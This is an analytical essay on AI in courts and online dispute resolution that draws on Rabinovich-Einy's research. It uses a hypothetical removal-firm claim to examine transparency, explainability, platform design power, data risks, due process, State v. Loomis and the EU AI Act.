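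The chapter concludes that the model outperformed the humans. This is plausible for the messages, since evaluators preferred the human version in only 16 percent of cases. The 62 percent figure doesn't show that the model chose interventions better, because it includes ties. Evaluators preferred the human's choice in the other 38 percent. If 30 percent of the cases were ties, for example, evaluators would have preferred the model's choice in only 32 percent, slightly less often than the human's. So there is better evidence that the model could word a message well than that it could choose the right intervention. The evaluators also weren't expert mediators, as the chapter acknowledges, and may have favored pleasant prose.

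The chapter also describes an experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in which an AI system wrote statements of common ground for groups of people who disagreed about public issues. Participants preferred its statements to those written by trained humans, and outside experts found them clearer, more informative and fairer. Views within the groups moved closer together, and the statements still included minority opinions. This is impressive evidence of a skill once thought of as human. But none of the participants stood to lose a house or a job by agreeing. A mediator in a real dispute also has to deal with people who bluff, hide documents or are afraid of each other.

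Neither study required the model to persuade two hostile parties to sign a settlement and keep to it. But the models tested were from 2024, and newer ones are considerably more capable. It would be unwise to defend human mediators by arguing that software can't sound understanding.

### What people accept and what is right

After reviewing this research, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy conclude that preferences for and against AI are "highly contextual". People tend to favour AI for accuracy, consistency and impartiality, and humans for discretion and empathy. Many studies find an overall aversion to algorithms, but under some conditions people find AI as acceptable as a human, or prefer it. They point out that much of the research predates advanced language models and often describes the AI to participants only vaguely, and they leave open whether the preferences it found will last.

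Some of the aversion may come from knowing that a machine is involved. In one set of experiments they cite, laypeople who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When they knew the source, they relied more on the lawyer. The researchers attributed this to a social norm that one ought to trust people over machines, and such norms can change quickly.

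The University of Haifa lists a forthcoming article, *Process Pluralism, AI and Legitimacy*, that Rabinovich-Einy wrote with Schwartz-Maor, Vera Shikhelman and Avital Mentovich. It is a scoping review, which maps the research on a question, and it covers trust in AI in both courts and informal processes. Such a review should be useful because studies in this field deal with decisions as different as bail and refunds. But it can't supply evidence from people who have used these systems, which seems scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) identified 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development in British civil, family and administrative justice, and found public evaluations for only a small minority.

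Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy end their 2026 chapter by asking whether society should hand the work over to algorithms completely if they come to perform as well as people even at its traditionally human parts. They leave the question open. They say their concern here is less about outcomes than about what it would mean, for individuals and for society, to go through a dispute with no space left for a human third party. Their wording would also allow a compromise in which a tribunal automates most of its work but still lets anyone who wants to speak to a person do so.

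Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that the legitimacy of law depends both on its being normatively correct and on a social acceptance that grows out of trust. But people might happily use a quick, friendly tribunal that wronged them, or distrust one that treated them justly. Rabinovich-Einy's surveys and Sela's experiments measure acceptance, so they can help a court that wants people to use its system and obey its orders, but they can't establish whether the court ought to build that system.

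Chen and colleagues discuss two legal philosophers who help to explain what might be wrong with full automation. Lon Fuller thought adjudication was special because it lets the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If their participation became meaningless, he thought, the process would no longer be adjudication. On his account, a machine that couldn't respond to reasons couldn't judge anyone, however accurate its predictions were. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

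Whether a machine can treat people with respect depends on what respect requires. If it means considering someone's argument and answering it, a machine could do that, perhaps more patiently than a judge with sixty cases on the list. But if it means recognition by another person who knows what it is like to be evicted or disbelieved, no improvement in software will provide it. The chapter's question matters only if something like the second view is right, and its authors don't argue for it.

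The law professor Eugene Volokh defends automated judging on different grounds, arguing in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that AI judges need only be at least as fair as human ones, not perfectly fair. The British barrister David Pannick has made a similar practical case, suggesting that a computer program might make criminal sentences more consistent, exclude irrelevant factors and save money on appeals. The argument is most persuasive for people who get little from the present system, such as the New York debtors who lose by default. They never speak to a judge, so denying them an automated hearing would not preserve any human contact.

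But Volokh's test leaves the moral question open, because Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy ask about a machine that has already passed it. A court with such a machine would still have to decide how much extra delay and expense to accept so that people can put their case to a human.

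## Who can see, question and control how the system decides?

Rabinovich-Einy distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency is openness about how a system works, what information it uses and which considerations it weighs. Explainability concerns the explanation given to the person affected. A court could publish all its code and still leave a losing party unable to understand the decision, or it could explain the decision to her in a clear letter while keeping the code secret.

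Rabinovich-Einy considers it almost impossible to work out how a modern AI system that learns its own rules reached a decision, what values guided it and whether it made a mistake. Systems can also be opaque for reasons other than their technology. eBay's original system ran on fixed steps, so its owner could have explained it to anyone.

### How a losing party gets stuck

Suppose Dana hires a removal firm. The firm breaks a wardrobe she bought a year earlier for $800 and arrives a day late, which costs her $150 in wages. A judge applying the law would award her $600 for the wardrobe and the full $150. Instead, an online court's software processes her claim and awards her $240. She can appeal to a judge.

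1. The notice gives a figure without reasons. Dana can't tell whether the software doubted her story, undervalued the wardrobe or ignored the wages.
2. The data may be at fault. If the software learned from past settlements, in which customers took whatever they could get quickly, it learned what people accept and not what the law gives them. To show this, Dana would need thousands of other people's records, most of them confidential.
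3. The model may be at fault. It may have learned that customers without photographs tend to exaggerate, and marked her down for having none. To show this, she would need to run her claim again with photographs added, and only the operator can do that.
4. The rule may be at fault. A programmer may have told the software to value furniture at 30 percent of its price after a year, although no law says so. To show this, she would need to see the rule.
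5. Since she doesn't know which of these to argue, she writes that $240 is too low. The judge has no reasons to examine either, and may let the figure stand because it came from a computer.

An explanation would help with some of these faults more than others. If Dana learned from a letter that the court had valued the wardrobe at 30 percent of its price, she could ask where that figure came from. But if the software had learned a low value from bad settlements, a letter about her own case would probably not reveal it. A researcher or legal aid charity with access to thousands of cases would have a better chance of finding that fault, so they need transparency more than an explanation of one case. The letter also has to give the real reason for the decision, and a language model's account of its own answer may not do that.

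Rabinovich-Einy mentions another school of thought, which puts less weight on transparency and holds that professionals can use an opaque tool well if they keep questioning its results. She cites research by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues on AI in medical imaging, in which the department that adopted AI most successfully was one whose staff routinely questioned the tool's answers. A judge could question Dana's award in the same way, but checking it properly might take as long as deciding the claim from scratch, in which case the court would save little time.

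Parties who check the AI Arbitrator's summary of their case have a narrower safeguard, since they can challenge its account of the facts but not yet its reasoning. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that some judges in ordinary courts use AI tools on their own initiative, and that some courts are trying to regulate this. Parties in those courts may not know that a judge has used AI, and so may not know there is anything to challenge.

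### Legitimacy and human opacity

Opacity also matters to people who never appeal. Rabinovich-Einy argues that a process will have difficulty meeting accepted standards of legitimacy if nobody knows how it works or what principles determine its results.

The argument is doubtful as a prediction about how people behave. People took their complaints to eBay in huge numbers, and few can have known much about how the software worked. But they had chosen to trade there and could leave, whereas Dana can't pick another legal system and a court can force her to obey its orders. So the argument is more persuasive as a claim about what a public court owes the people under its power.

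People are opaque too. Judges may not know why they decided as they did, and juries usually give no reasons. Software is easier to question in one respect, because an auditor could submit Dana's claim a hundred times, changing one fact each time, which wouldn't be practical with a judge. But the auditor can do this only if the operator allows it. Judges already work under rules that require reasons and provide for appeals, while a court that buys software has to create equivalent rules for it.

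### Power over the form and the offer

Giving Dana's claim back to a human judge would solve only part of the problem, because before the judge sees it, other people have decided which questions are on the online form, which answers Dana can choose and what happens if she does nothing. These people may be engineers or user-experience specialists. Some work for profit-making companies, which has led critics to worry about the privatisation of the courts.

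| Design choice | Version that favours the firm | Version that protects Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The form asks only about damage, so the lost wages never enter the claim | The form also asks about delay and what it cost |
| Preset answers | The menu of remedies stops at half the purchase price | The menu includes full compensation, with a box for anything it leaves out |
| Default path | The claim closes if she ignores an offer for seven days | The claim goes to the judge if she ignores an offer |
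| Information | Only the firm knows how similar claims ended | Both sides see what judges awarded in similar claims |
| Data | The operator may sell or share her file | The court keeps her file only to run and check the service |

If the designers chose the middle column throughout, Dana could accept $200 for a claim worth $750 without any judge having made a mistake.

The information row matters most for repeat players. They have always been able to learn from their own cases, but Rabinovich-Einy argues that AI has changed this dramatically because it can systematically analyse large numbers of judgments, arbitration awards and settlements.

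Suppose the removal firm knows from thousands of past claims, for each of which a judge would award $600, that 70 percent of customers accept a first offer of $200 and the other 30 percent go on to the judge. The firm then pays an average of 0.7 × $200 + 0.3 × $600 = $320 per claim, a little over half of what it owes. Dana knows only her own claim and offer. If she could see what judges usually award, she would probably refuse the $200. Rabinovich-Einy points out that better information could also moderate exaggerated demands. The firm might therefore gain something from sharing it.

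Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh argue that preset answers help people who find it hard to describe a legal problem, and that fixed procedures leave experienced litigants less room for tactics. The proposed New York system for debt cases applied this idea. Its designers chose the wording so that debtors would not sign away their rights without realising it. Parties who chose to use the system could communicate only through the platform, using menus of prescribed phrases. A debtor could leave the negotiation at any point and ask for legal help or a mediator.

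The two authors also think software could open up the design of court procedure to people other than lawyers, who have long dominated it. British Columbia's tribunal focused heavily on users' experience when designing its software, and charities that represent people without lawyers have been able to comment on court systems. This could help new procedures reflect the needs of groups that nobody consulted about the old ones.

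People who are consulted on a system's design don't necessarily control it. The New York team submitted its design to the court in June 2017, and expected that the company that won the contract might modify it. A month earlier, Tyler Technologies, which already sold court management and filing software to about 900 American counties, had bought Modria, a company founded by the designers of the eBay system. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh saw the purchase as a sign of confidence in online justice. It also means that a court could depend on one supplier for filing, case management and negotiation, and might find it expensive to insist on a different default.

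This kind of pressure is behind the DRA Lab's warning that, without a theory of just automation, platforms' motives and courts' wish to cut caseloads will shape how automation develops. Neither motive is sinister. In courts using Matterhorn, the average time to close a case fell from between 30 and 60 days to under eight, and many drivers were presumably glad. But a court that judged its system only by speed would also count Dana's claim, which closed after seven days of silence, as a success.

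### What happens to the record of a dispute

Online systems record far more about each case than courts or mediators traditionally have. According to Rabinovich-Einy, these records could prevent disputes or harm the people involved in them.

*AI and the Future of Disputing* (2025), which she wrote with Katsh and Schwartz-Maor, builds on a 1981 model by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, in which a dispute passes through naming, blaming and claiming. Dana names the problem when she sees the broken wardrobe as a wrong rather than bad luck, blames the firm when she holds it responsible, and claims when she asks for money. The 2025 paper adds prevention, in which AI searches dispute data for patterns and likely sources of conflict. For example, if 40 customers reported broken furniture in a month, someone could intervene before the firm moved another customer's furniture.

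Prevention can be as simple as changing a form. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh cite the neighbourhood website Nextdoor, which said it had reduced racist posts by 75 percent by asking people extra questions when they posted about crime and safety. They also imagine a much more ambitious system that would make a defendant compensate people who have not sued and may not know that they could.

That would help the many people who never claim, but would also make the court partly an investigator. The removal firm would need a chance to dispute the pattern, as Dana needs a chance to dispute her award. The two authors call prevention by courts uncharted territory that needs careful ethical and regulatory thought, but propose no rules for it.

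They are more specific about the dangers of keeping the data. Records may be inaccurate, hackers may steal them, and companies or public bodies may obtain them and use them to discriminate. Dana's file might show that she can't afford to miss a day's work, which would interest an employer or a lender. Removing her name might not protect her, since researchers have shown how to identify people in supposedly anonymous Netflix data.

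This makes it harder to monitor for bias. A court can check whether poor or minority claimants receive less only if it has, or can estimate, information about their income and race. Having more of this information helps the court detect unfairness but also increases the damage a leak would do.

### Her remedies

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh want courts to monitor algorithms rigorously, including the values behind their design and their effects on groups such as women, minorities and consumers. They also argue that courts should not copy the secrecy of private platforms. Being open about how a public system uses data and what rules govern it could set an example for the private sector.

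These aims are sensible, but they leave a court much to decide. The 2017 article doesn't settle who should do the monitoring, how large a gap between groups should trigger action, or whether the court would then have to switch the system off. It also leaves open whether openness means publishing code, training data or just statistics, and what to do if a supplier claims a trade secret. It acknowledges that transparency has limits as a cure for bias.

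The model procedural rules planned in her European Research Council project may add detail, but there is no draft of them on CORDIS. The most useful rules for Dana would cover what reasons she receives, how long she has to object and whether she can insist on a human decision.

In the meantime, Rabinovich-Einy offers four principles for research. They are easier to understand when applied to Dana's court.

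- **Process affects outcome.** Procedures influence results, and they also matter to people in their own right. A researcher could compare awards before and after the court stopped closing claims after seven days of silence.
- **Context matters.** A process for vulnerable people should differ from one for large businesses, and automation may affect groups in ways that nobody can predict. Good results in traffic cases wouldn't show that the software suits Dana's claim.
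- **Theory and evidence belong together.** Case files can reveal that most customers accept $200, but it takes a theory of fairness to explain what is wrong with that.
- **People's perceptions count alongside "objective" data.** Dana may feel that the court heard her and still receive too little, or receive the right sum and feel ignored. Rabinovich-Einy thinks such mismatches can teach researchers about human nature as well as about technology.

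The principles set out what a researcher should study, but they don't give a court a way to decide whether to approve a system. Courts could even draw opposite conclusions from the commitment to context. One might require only light safeguards for small claims because little money is at stake, while another might require strong ones because people like Dana rarely have lawyers.

Rabinovich-Einy also points to guidance from a Council of Europe body, the Israel Bar and the judiciary of England and Wales. She reports that such documents emphasise fairness, transparency and accountability, which are again aims more than procedures.

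### Due process and its critics

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), which Rabinovich-Einy cites in both 2017 and 2025, contains some of the missing detail. Citron, an American law professor, studied public agencies that used software to decide matters such as welfare benefits. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system. In effect, they changed the law while translating it into code, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need.

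Citron proposed that agencies test their software, publish its source code and keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposed that officials who hear appeals learn about people's tendency to trust computers, and explain how far they relied on one. An audit trail would quickly expose the made-up 30 percent rule in Dana's case. It would be less useful against a model that had learned a bad pattern from past settlements, because there would be no single rule to find.

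Ari Waldman is more sceptical about procedure. In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019), he argues that safeguards such as impact assessments and explanations can make automated decisions look legitimate without changing a company's choices. He wants independent scrutiny of whether the systems respect values such as equality. Rabinovich-Einy cites him for the point that a sense of fair treatment can't replace a substantive view of fairness, but she doesn't take up his broader challenge. That omission matters because her project is meant to produce model procedural rules. A court could follow all of Citron's advice and give Dana a well-documented explanation, and she could still get the same $240.

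Her 2025 article discusses the risk-scoring tool COMPAS but not *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on the use of such tools. A Wisconsin judge considered Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret and he couldn't test its accuracy.

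The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score, even though neither he nor the judge could see how the tool weighted them. He could therefore challenge the facts about himself but not the rule or the model. The court also held that a score may not determine the sentence, that the judge must give independent reasons, and that the report to the judge must carry warnings, including one about the secrecy of the method. The warnings don't include the information a judge needs to decide how much caution to use.

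Rabinovich-Einy cites the European Union's AI Act in a footnote as an example of regulation, but doesn't discuss what it requires of courts. The Act classes AI as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The same applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative uses fall outside this category. According to the Act's preamble, a human must still make the final decision.

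Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. When a decision significantly affects someone, the Act also gives them a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. That would help Dana if the court relied on such a system. But the high-risk category covers tools for those who resolve disputes, so it probably wouldn't include the removal firm's own software for predicting which customers will accept $200. It might also exclude a simple online form with no question about her wages.

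The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which Rabinovich-Einy's footnote also cites, already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It offers less protection when a human makes the final decision, even if that person usually accepts the software's suggestions.
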